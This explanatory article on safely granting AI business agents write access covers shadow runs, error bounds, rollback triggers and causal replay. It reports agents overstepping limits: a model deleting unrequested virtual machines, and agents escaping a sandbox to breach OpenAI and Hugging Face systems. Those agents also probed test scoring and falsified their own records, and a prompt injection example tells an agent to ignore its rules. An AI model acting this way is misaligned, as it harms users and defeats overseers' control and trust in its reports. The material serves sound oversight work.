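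The second comparison does involve a forecast. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's public release, a simulation suggested that the model would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored staff using the model. In one case, a user had allowed it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files, possibly including someone's unsaved work. A shadow run should predict this kind of write, and the forecast was at least right that such actions would become more frequent.

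Still, the report's text offers only that one sentence about similar increases as confirmation. The simulation also started partly from staff conversations with an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the task easier than forecasting a model nobody has used. The monitor that found the misconduct in real use was also OpenAI's own. For Astra, the company reports that serious flags fell from 73 to 34 in simulation, but it gives no matching figure from live use. It describes such results as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of what will happen among outside customers.

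The study and these reports don't show an outside team checking an agent forecast against live behaviour. They also don't describe a company that ran a business agent in shadow mode, launched it, and compared its proposed writes with its real ones. Companies may have made such comparisons privately or published them elsewhere. Until the shop sees one for an agent like its own, it still has to test whether shadow and live refunds agree.

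To check its forecast later, the shop should record its expected rate of wrong refunds before launch, along with the exact definition of "wrong", and keep a working copy of the simulator and the checking program that produced the number. OpenAI could not fairly check its predictions for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much that the old estimates and the new measurements were no longer comparable.

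## Deciding when to grant write access

Suppose the shop's agent has handled 10,000 tickets in shadow mode and proposed the same action as the clerk on 98% of them. This is probably the best evidence the shop has, though the rate may be somewhat different in live use. It still isn't enough to justify letting the agent issue refunds, because it only measures how often the agent and the clerk agreed.

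### Agreement with staff is not correctness

An agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. If the agent and the clerks agree on 98% of 10,000 tickets, the other 200 may all be harmless, such as a refund where the clerk offered a spare lid and the customer would have been happy with either. But those 200 may also include every costly mistake the agent made, such as refunds to the wrong person.

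The agreements need checking too, because clerks make mistakes. Suppose an experienced manager judges all 10,000 tickets:

| Result | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Same action, right | 9,740 |
| Same action, wrong | 60 |
| Different actions, both acceptable | 110 |
| Different actions, only the agent right | 40 |
| Different actions, only the clerk right | 50 |

The agent made 110 mistakes and the clerks made 100. Sixty of the agent's mistakes were in cases where it agreed with the clerks, perhaps because both used the same outdated list of return periods. A manager who read only the disagreements would find the other 50. If the shop instead counted every disagreement as an error by the agent, it would wrongly count 150 acceptable decisions as mistakes.

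High agreement is also easy to reach when most tickets have the same answer. If clerks grant 95% of refund requests, an agent that grants all of them agrees with the clerks 95% of the time without reading a single complaint. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The agent that always grants refunds scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), two graders agree on 90% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't reveal mistakes that the agent and the clerks share.

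An overall score can also hide poor performance for one group of customers. *Shadow to Autopilot*, another post on the tianpan.co blog, warns that a 20% drop in accuracy for a tenth of the traffic can go unnoticed in the average. The shop's agent could match the clerks on all 9,000 tickets in English but only 800 of the 1,000 in other languages, and still have an overall agreement of 98%.

Whoever judges the tickets should decide on the right action before seeing what the agent proposed. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 participants in which steps that made people think for themselves reduced their tendency to accept an AI's wrong answers, while explanations did not. Later events can also show who was right, but GitHub advises recording who made each later change and whether it was automatic. For example, if a script closes every ticket after 30 days, a closed ticket isn't evidence that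 the agent was right to propose closing it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the manager finds no bad refunds at all in $n$ proposals. If each proposal independently has a probability $p$ of being bad, the chance of $n$ good ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

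The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 400 refunds a day, the bound allows the following:

| Clean refunds in the shadow run | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad refunds the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 104 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 4 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every two and a half days |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 every ten days |

After more than a week without a mistake, the shop still can't rule out 12 bad refunds a month. That figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, but the shop can't confirm that from this record.

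Some systems let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber point out that an agent that gets one action in four wrong could still meet that requirement. They work for Pheo, which makes a gate for agents. They propose basing the required number of approvals on the error rate an operator can tolerate. An operator who tolerates 5% would need 59 clean approvals in a row, and one who tolerates 2% would need 149.

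In their scheme, the count restarts after a failure, and they calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average to reach 59. An agent right at the limit of what the operator tolerates will therefore eventually pass, in about a day at 400 refunds a day. The shop should instead fix the number of refunds in advance and count every mistake among them. One mistake raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the shop would need roughly 4,700 refunds instead of 3,000 to stay below 1 in 1,000.

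The bound also assumes that the manager notices every bad refund. If she misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which uses the same rule for medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The shop can measure the manager's miss rate by mixing 40 deliberately wrong refunds into the pile and counting how many she finds. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend such checks because a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or an inattentive reviewer.

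*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that separate 95% bounds on several kinds of error don't give 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. To have that confidence for ten kinds of error, the shop has to use a bound of about $5.3/n$ for each.

### Why 3,000 refunds can count as fewer

The refunds also have to be independent, and real ones often aren't. If a delivery of 20 kettles arrives with the same cracked lid, the agent will probably handle all 20 complaints in the same way. A rough correction from survey statistics is

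$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of refunds in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 20 and $\rho = 0.2$, the 3,000 refunds count as 625. The bound rises to about 0.5%, or nearly two bad refunds a day. Running the same ticket ten times helps to measure how much the agent varies, but it doesn't add ten independent tickets.

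The bound covers only the kinds of ticket in the shadow run. Suppose the run took place in November, and in January a tenth of all tickets concern unwanted presents, which the agent has never handled. The agent could get all of them wrong, which would bring the overall error rate to about 10%. Customers may also change their behaviour after the launch. If word spreads that the shop pays small claims automatically, people may file false claims of a kind that no clerk saw in November.

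A new model version is in effect a new agent, so its count starts at zero. A change to the agent's instructions or tools raises the same problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models can break an agent's workflow, which forces some teams to keep running old ones alongside them. The shop can still use the old record to check the new version's first step on all the stored tickets within hours, but it needs a new shadow run to test the later steps. The rules for granting access in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) don't allow evidence that has expired or no longer applies to support a promotion.

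### Reviewing the risky cases first

A random sample of tickets contains few of the cases that could cost the most. Suppose 240 of the month's 12,000 refunds are above $300, and the manager has time to review 600. She can choose them at random, which would include about 12 of the large refunds, or review all 240 large refunds and 360 of the others.

| | Random sample | All large refunds first |
|---|---|---|
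| Large refunds reviewed | about 12 | 240 |
| Bound for large refunds, if all are right | 22% | 1.2% |
| Other refunds reviewed | about 588 | 360 |
| Bound for other refunds, if all are right | 0.5% | 0.8% |

With the same amount of work, the shop learns far more about large refunds and only slightly less about the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight the results by each group's share of the traffic. If the manager finds three mistakes, all in large refunds, the estimate is 3 in 12,000, not 3 in 600.

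The shop can also write tickets meant to make the agent fail, such as a complaint about someone else's order or an email with hidden instructions. These show whether a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen with real customers.

### GitHub's rollout ladder

Reviewing proposals tells the shop nothing about what happens when the agent carries them out. GitHub's guide to introducing agents on its platform separates these two questions. The system, Agentic Workflows, runs agents on software projects and gives them read-only permissions by default, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub recommends four stages:

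| Stage | What happens to a write | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | The agent only reports | Whether its analysis is useful |
| Staged | The system skips the write and shows a preview | What the agent would do |
| Shadow evaluation | The write changes a disposable copy | Whether the write path works |
| Production | The write changes the real system | How the agent performs in real use |

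The write path is everything between the agent's decision and the changed data, and it can fail even if every decision is right. For the shop, a disposable copy could be a test account with the payment provider and a small order database. Its engineers could then test three things that a preview can't show:

- **Permissions.** The agent's key may allow refunds in dollars but not in euros, or it may allow more than the shop intended.
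- **Duplicates.** An engineer cuts the connection just after the provider makes a payment, so the agent never gets a reply. If it tries again, the provider should recognise the repeated request and not pay twice.
- **Concurrency.** Two tickets about the same order arrive at once. Both runs see "refunded so far: $0" and both issue the refund, unless the database or the provider prevents it.

A working write path will also carry out wrong refunds, so the shop needs both the preview and the disposable copy. According to GitHub, the preview is usually enough when the main risk is a poor decision.

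Before giving the agent full production access, the shop can have a clerk approve each real write. This limits the damage, but at 400 refunds a day the clerk can quickly start approving out of habit. *Shadow to Autopilot* suggests measuring how long each approval takes, since someone who approves in 0.3 seconds isn't reading. A clerk with four hours a day has 36 seconds per refund to check all 400, or six minutes per refund to check only 40. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper, predicts that at high volume, checking a sample catches more errors than approving every action, but it doesn't test this. Checking afterward also works best for actions the shop can still undo.

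### Granting access one action at a time

For some actions, no realistic shadow run is long enough. If the shop could tolerate only one mistake in a million refunds, it would need a shadow run of three million refunds without a mistake, which would take more than 20 years. The shop should therefore grant the agent access to each kind of action separately, depending on how easily it can undo a mistake and how much the mistake would cost.

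*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action fully reversible. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent's owner must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A call to `update_record` can meet all three if the shop saves the old record first. A refund or an email can't meet them, because the shop can't take either back by itself.

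Restoring a saved copy can erase changes that other people have made since it was saved. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files after a simulated colleague had edited them, they lost the colleague's work. Merging the changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes were left for a person to resolve. If a clerk has added a note to an order since the agent changed it, the shop should undo only the agent's change.

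Classifying actions partly depends on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from reads to irreversible effects. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the most serious class. But when Sufi reviewed a selection of the labels with an AI's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more serious. When the shop is unsure about an action, it should choose the stricter class.

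Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't determine how much a mistake will cost. An email with the wrong greeting is irreversible but harmless, while a wrong price in the catalogue is easy to correct but can be expensive within an hour. For refunds, a limit on the value of each one reduces the loss from mistakes. If the agent makes 400 refunds a day and 1 in 1,000 is bad, a $50 limit keeps the average loss to at most $20 a day, compared with $200 for a $500 limit. But a faulty update could make every refund wrong at once, so the shop also needs a limit on the day's total, set slightly above that of a normal day.

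The shop's first set of permissions might look like this:

| Action | Access |
|---|---|
| Mark an order as refunded | Automatic, with the old record saved |
| Refund up to $50 | Automatic after 3,000 clean shadow refunds of this kind, within a daily total |
| Refund above $50 | A manager approves |
| Email from a fixed template | Automatic |
| Email in the agent's own words | A clerk approves |

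*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for running scientific computations that uses a similar division. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without approval, but need approval to write elsewhere or submit a computation. A study by Taneja and Weber suggests how much work this can save. In their test, an agent installing software triggered 170 checks, 145 of them for ordinary commands. An operator who allowed those commands would have had only 25 checks to deal with.

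A good record with one action shouldn't count towards another. After 3,000 correct emails, the shop knows little about how well the agent handles refunds. Jarmak's scheme likewise widens access one class of action at a time and doesn't use evidence from one class to justify access to another.

Separate permissions can be dangerous when combined. If `update_record` can change a customer's bank details and `issue_refund` pays into the stored account, an agent with both permissions can send money to a thief. The `update_record` permission should therefore exclude payment details.

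The gate can also take earlier calls into account. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks through a gate that, once the agent had read data, required approval for any call that could send data out. It would have required approval in all 29 cases where they could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for a gate that required approval only for writes. All 11 extra cases involved opening web pages, so the result depends on treating a page visit as a possible leak.

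### When to return an agent to shadow mode

Taking access away should be easier than granting it. In the design by Weber and Taneja, a person must authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy, but the system reduces it automatically when quality falls. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also allows reductions without permission. Its triggers for a reduction include a failed safety check, a lasting difference between the agent's live and shadow results, and signs that the incoming work has changed.

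For the shop, a single refund to the wrong customer could justify suspending automatic refunds. Smaller mistakes need a threshold that allows for chance. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop expects 0.4 bad refunds a day. Two or more in a day would happen by chance about once every 16 days, and three or more about once every 126 days, so three in a day is a reasonable trigger for suspension. A new model version, new refund rules or a fault in the log should also return the agent to shadow mode, without waiting for a bad refund. Only the affected action has to return to shadow mode, so an agent that loses access to refunds can still send template emails.

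These triggers work only if someone keeps checking the agent's work. If a clerk reviews a tenth of the refunds and the error rate rises to 1%, the agent makes four mistakes a day, but the clerk sees one only every two and a half days on average. Once the agent handles the tickets alone, the shop also can no longer compare its work with the clerks'. The shop could keep sending 5% of tickets to clerks and run the agent in shadow mode on those tickets. This would also keep the clerks in practice for when they have to take over again.

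*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before an agent regains access, so that it doesn't keep gaining and losing it. The shop can use that time to find the cause of the problem and start a new shadow run with the corrected agent.

### What companies do now

Many companies still rely on people to judge their agents. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025. Among the 31 respondents with agents in live or pilot use who answered the question, 74% evaluated them with human reviewers and 52% used a language model as a judge. The study describes human evaluation as the main method, but respondents could choose several answers. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers. Some limited the risk by giving agents read-only access or checking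 their writes in a sandbox first. The sample came partly from the researchers' professional networks, and agents have improved considerably since the study.

A more recent survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies whether they let agents change live software or systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of companies with autonomous agents already did so or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Only 32% already allowed it, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

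The survey had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them from companies with autonomous agents. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July respondents were a separate group. Even with a random sample of about 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The August group included more people who make the final decision on buying AI, but the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. An earlier round had put the share at two-thirds, according to a VentureBeat text republished by Machine Learning Times. The rise from two-thirds to 75% and the fall to 56% could reflect differences between the samples as much as a change of mind.

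Plumb also reports that 61% of respondents whose companies test before launch had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail with customers in the past year. The figure doesn't show how many others passed and worked well, so it isn't a failure rate.

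## Using replay to explain an incident

An agent can pass every test and still make a bad write after launch. Suppose the shop's agent now issues refunds of up to $50 on its own. A customer writes that the teapot in order 51077 is lovely, but the $12 mug in order 51102 arrived broken. The agent makes four calls:

1. `read_order` for order 51077, the teapot
2. `issue_refund` for $48, the price of the teapot
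3. `update_record`, which marks order 51077 as refunded
4. `send_email`, which tells the customer that her money is on its way

The customer points out the mistake, and the shop wants to know why it happened and how to prevent it.

### Four questions about one refund

| Question | What the shop needs |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The log, checked against the payment provider's list of refunds |
| Which step caused it? | Re-execution with one step changed |
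| Which rule would have stopped it? | Policy replay |
| Does the fix work? | Policy replay, re-execution or both, depending on the fix |

The log shows that the agent refunded an undamaged teapot and never opened the order with the mug. This suggests that the wrong lookup caused the mistaken refund, but doesn't confirm it. The agent might have refunded the teapot even after opening the right order, perhaps because the customer mentioned the teapot first. The shop can find out only by running the agent again.

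The shop doesn't need to run the agent to find a rule that would have stopped the refund. For example, it could pass the stored refund through the gate under a rule that sends refunds to a manager whenever the ticket mentions more than one order. It should also test the rule on the month's other refunds, because the rule may hold up hundreds of correct ones. Even if the rule works, it doesn't explain why the agent looked up the wrong order. The agent would still make that mistake, and a manager would have to notice it.

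How to test the fix depends on what the shop changes. A new rule needs a policy replay, followed by a rerun to see how the agent responds when the gate stops the refund. New instructions or a new model need only the rerun. If the shop changes only a tool's code, it can run that code on the recorded call and take the rest from the log.

### Changing one step and running on

Causal replay tests whether a step caused an outcome by changing the step and letting the agent continue. For the teapot, the shop's engineers would do the following:

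1. In a closed environment with simulated writes, they restore the data and the agent's conversation to the moment before the first call.
2. They replace the agent's lookup with one for order 51102, the mug.
3. They let the agent finish the ticket and check whether it refunds $12 for the mug and nothing else.
4. They repeat this until they have ten runs.
5. They make ten more runs from the same moment with the original lookup.

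Suppose 8 of 10 runs end correctly with the new lookup, and 3 of 10 with the original. In those three, the agent notices that order 51077 contains no mug and opens the other order.

The last ten runs are the control. Without them, the shop would credit the new lookup with all eight successes, although about three would probably have happened anyway. If $k$ is the number of runs of each kind, and $Y_i$ is 1 when run $i$ ends correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated effect is

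$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_i(\text{new action}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_i(\text{original action}) = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5.$$

The replay needs a control that keeps the original lookup, because the agent chooses its words partly at random and a run that failed once may succeed the next time with nothing changed. The control also accounts for side effects of the restart, such as a new login token replacing an expired one. It has to begin at the same step as the changed runs, because an agent that restarts earlier has more chances to correct itself before the refund goes out and it is too late.

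Twenty runs give a very uncertain first indication. The estimated improvement is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 74. Under Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the new lookup made no difference. With 40 runs of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 29 and 65 points. The engineers also have to allow for the number of steps they test, because if they test 60 steps that have no effect, about three will seem to matter at the usual 5% threshold.

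### Finding the last chance to avoid a failure

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for such tests, released in June 2026. The tool keeps everything before a given step, then repeatedly has the same model choose again at that step and runs the agent to the end. If the outcome often changes, the failure was still avoidable at that point. This basic test doesn't require anyone to think of a better action, but users can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model.

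In one of Shah's examples, a support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call causes the harm, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

When the agent chooses again at an early step, it also chooses again at every later step. A harmless first step can therefore seem important because the agent happens to decide better at the third. To address this, Shah looks for the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect, the "point of commitment" after which the failure is settled.

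The point of commitment may come later than the original mistake. In the teapot run, the agent still corrects itself in about three runs out of ten after the wrong lookup. If enough runs confirmed this, Shah's rule would select the refund call because it is the last chance to avoid the payment, even though the mistake began one call earlier. The shop could address both by adding a check before refunds and improving how the agent picks an order.

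Some failures require two mistakes. For example, an agent might pay for the wrong item only if it opens the wrong order and also skips checking the item's name. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so testing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps.

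To test the method, Shah built a small artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both fail. The published figures imply that each of these steps fails 30% of the time when the model chooses again.

| Steps kept as they were in the failed run | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| One | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Keeping one mistake adds 0.21 to the chance of a bad outcome if the other step is rerun, and 0.7 if it isn't. The average is 0.455 for each step, or 0.91 in total. Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing for a third step that had no influence. These estimates confirm that the calculation works when the cause is known. Shah validated the tool only on artificial models like this one, and its demonstrations use simulated tools, so it isn't clear how often it would find the right step in a real incident.

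### Can another model find and repair the mistake?

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used causal replay to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. Its simulated company resembles the shop, with agents that compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and gave each one to 13 models. They told each model that the run had failed, but not why, and asked it to name one step and one replacement action.

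To restore the state, the system repeated every recorded action before that step and checked that each result matched the record exactly. It then carried out the replacement action and let the original agent continue on its own, in five runs. Another five runs used the agent's original action. The diagnosing model couldn't pass advice to the agent, because the system removed or shortened free text in the replacement.

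The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51 percentage points over the control, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and in a separate test that setting improved Haiku's result by 15 points. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

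When the researchers restarted the runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. At the steps the models chose, subtracting the control lowered the models' scores by 2 to 12 points. The correction would probably be larger for ordinary incidents, because the researchers kept only failures that happened again in at least four of five restarts. They also tried to collect such failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but only three of its failures recurred in fresh attempts. After a restart with no change, those three runs succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so without a control even a useless repair would have seemed to work.

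In one of the 62 runs, an agent compensated a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email, after which all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead increased the last refund before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in the control, which kept the original amount. Without the control, nobody could have measured that this change made the outcome worse.

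A successful repair doesn't show where a failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could fix the run, and both repairs count under their score. The shop might prefer to change step 5, since an agent that hasn't read the policy will probably make other mistakes.

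A model that explains failures well may also be a poor choice for preventing them. In a second test, five models watched runs live and could replace one irreversible action before it happened, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate of the failing runs by 45 points when it diagnosed them afterwards but by only 31 when it watched them live. It often intervened too early by having the agent read another document, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

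These results come from one simulated company with small models as the agents, and one of those models produced 41 of the 62 failures. The shop can't use the figures to predict how many of its own incidents a model could repair, but it could apply the same procedure to them.

### Why reading the record isn't enough

A person or a model can explain a failure more quickly by reading the log and naming the cause. In their November 2026 position paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a reading can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They ask anyone who blames an agent's history to back the claim with an experiment in which the same agent continues from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the suspected respect. They also accept a less demanding method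 of estimating the cause if its developers have checked it against such experiments.

In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's first example, a collection of test runs, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through an online service's response. That is about what we would expect if service responses were no more dangerous than other routes, because 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered their attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the targeted behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between services and local files.

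The shop could make the same mistake with the teapot. If most wrong refunds follow tickets that mention two orders, a reader may conclude that a second order confuses the agent. But that pattern doesn't explain the errors if most tickets of any kind mention two orders.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change a history. Applied to the shop's ticket, they would look like this:

- **Repair an error.** The engineers correct a wrong order number in the conversation.
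- **Change the source.** The same sentence about the teapot appears as a note from a clerk instead of a message from the customer.
- **Replace text with neutral text of the same length.** The praise for the teapot becomes a remark about the weather. If the agent now refunds the mug more often, the praise mattered, and not just the length of the message.
- **Insert an error.** The engineers add a wrong order number to a ticket that the agent handled correctly, and see whether it makes the same mistake.

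The history also has to match the restored data. If the engineers delete an earlier refund from the conversation but leave it in the database, the agent faces a contradiction that wasn't there in the original incident. To study the refund's full effect, they have to restore the state from before it happened.

The paper's second example shows how a restored state can be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and ran a fixed program in it, with no language model involved. The restored data matched the saved data exactly, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

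The saved states lacked the position of the random-number generator, the same kind of gap that Liu and Lu found in AppWorld. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another because they all started from the same wrong position, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. After the researchers saved the generator's position too, all 24 states matched the original run. The shop should compare a restored run with the original, or with a separate rerun from the beginning, as well as with other restored copies.

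The mismatches never changed the final test result in this experiment, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether the mismatches would affect a language model's decisions. When a test compares success rates, the reruns have to give the same range of outcomes as the original situation, but they don't have to reproduce the original run step by step.

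The paper says none of the earlier replay methods it examined reports a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. It considers Shah's tool the closest to its proposed standard but says Shah gives no such number. The exact check in *ReplayRCA*, which the paper doesn't discuss, covers the steps before the change, and that company's tools contain no randomness. An exact check would be harder for the shop because its payment provider can fail unpredictably.

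### Predicting the result without a replay

Testing every step of a 60-step run, with ten changed continuations and ten controls per step, takes 1,200 reruns. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) instead train a small program to predict from the record alone which events would matter most in a replay.

The program turns the record into a graph of messages, tool calls and stored notes, and calculates 13 features for each event, such as how many other events depend on it and how uncertain the agent seemed. To get training data, the researchers removed events one at a time, replayed the runs and measured how much the outcome and path changed. The trained program ranks the events of a new run within milliseconds, without calling a language model.

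The program's top five contained 93% of the events it should have found in types of run it hadn't seen in training. Choosing five events at random found 45%, so the task was fairly easy. A simpler formula using the same features found 73%. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that replay is still more accurate for anyone able to do enough reruns.

The program can't correct errors in the replays it learned from. Those replays always gave the same result for the same change, while a real agent would need several runs and a control. They also only removed events and never replaced one with a better action, and in the teapot run, removing the lookup could have quite a different effect from correcting it. Most of the training runs came from adapted collections of questions and short programming tasks, not from business agents.

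The researchers also trained a version on another benchmark, in which people had marked the single decisive mistake in each run. It found the marked step in 37% of automatically generated runs and 24% of hand-made ones. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records, scored 39% and 19%. Both methods were wrong more often than right, so neither should be used alone to decide what caused an incident. A team with a 60-step failure could still use the program to pick five steps to test, which would take 100 reruns instead of 1,200. The four-call teapot run is short enough to test every step.

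### Turning the incident into a test

After fixing the code, the shop has to make sure that nobody reintroduces the fault later. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to turn a recorded incident into an automatic test. The system, from September 2026, records the input and output at each point where the agent's program calls a model, calls a tool or chooses which part of the program runs next. In a replay, developers choose which of these points run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded output.

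Suppose the shop changes `issue_refund` so that it rejects a refund unless the customer has reported that order as damaged. The test takes the model's original $48 refund request from the record and runs the new code on it, using a test copy of the order data. The test passes if the code rejects the refund. It uses the recorded request because the live model might not repeat the mistake.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, each with an unsafe tool and a corrected version. In one, the agent used the order number as the refund amount. In another, it read a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares as a request to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The others involved a wrong currency, an email to too many people, a substituted bank account and a deleted production file. In all six cases, the test failed with the unsafe code, passed with the corrected code, and still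 passed after a harmless change to its wording.

They compared this with a common kind of test that takes every output from the record, including the tool's. That test failed for every version of the code, even the corrected one, because the tool never ran and its recorded result was always unsafe.

The researchers then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see how many their tests would detect.

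| Result of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| The test noticed it | 51 |
| The tool still made the same decision on the recorded input, or never reached the changed code | 110 |
| The change affected only other output, such as a status label | 31 |

None of the 141 unnoticed changes allowed the recorded unsafe action. But the 110 in the second row show how little a test based on one incident covers. If a later change to `issue_refund` affected only orders with several damaged items, the teapot test would still pass. The shop also needs tests with invented refunds on both sides of each limit.

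Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, and used simulated models with fixed answers. Each incident had only three steps. The results show that the mechanism works in simple cases, but not how many faults it would find in a company's software. The system checks how often the program reaches each recorded point but not in what order, so it could miss two calls that have swapped places.

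The test also can't show whether the customer gets her $12, because that depends on what the agent does after the rejection. To find out, the shop has to restore the ticket with the new code in place and let the real model continue several times, with the old code as a control. The fix works if the agent then opens the order with the mug. If it keeps requesting the same refund or gives up, the shop has prevented a loss, but the customer still hasn't received her money.

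### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from records of a much larger incident. During OpenAI's security tests, agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model that ran with reduced safeguards.

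Two reports appeared on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

In its technical report, OpenAI reconstructs events from early May to 20 July. In May, agents started leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced the activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI shut down the affected system and closed some of the gaps, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It now acknowledges that some of the early signals could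 have led to a faster response. CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the outside advisers that helped check the main findings.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a shorter period in more detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

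Even these records left parts of the incident unclear. The data lacked a small part of the relevant communication, and some timestamps were reconstructions. The investigators didn't know why many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own record. A replay from such a transcript could restore a state that never existed. Repeating the recorded commands might expose some of the changes, because a false command may not produce the recorded result.

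The investigation also had limits that more data wouldn't have removed. OpenAI asked METR to assess the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. METR's remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

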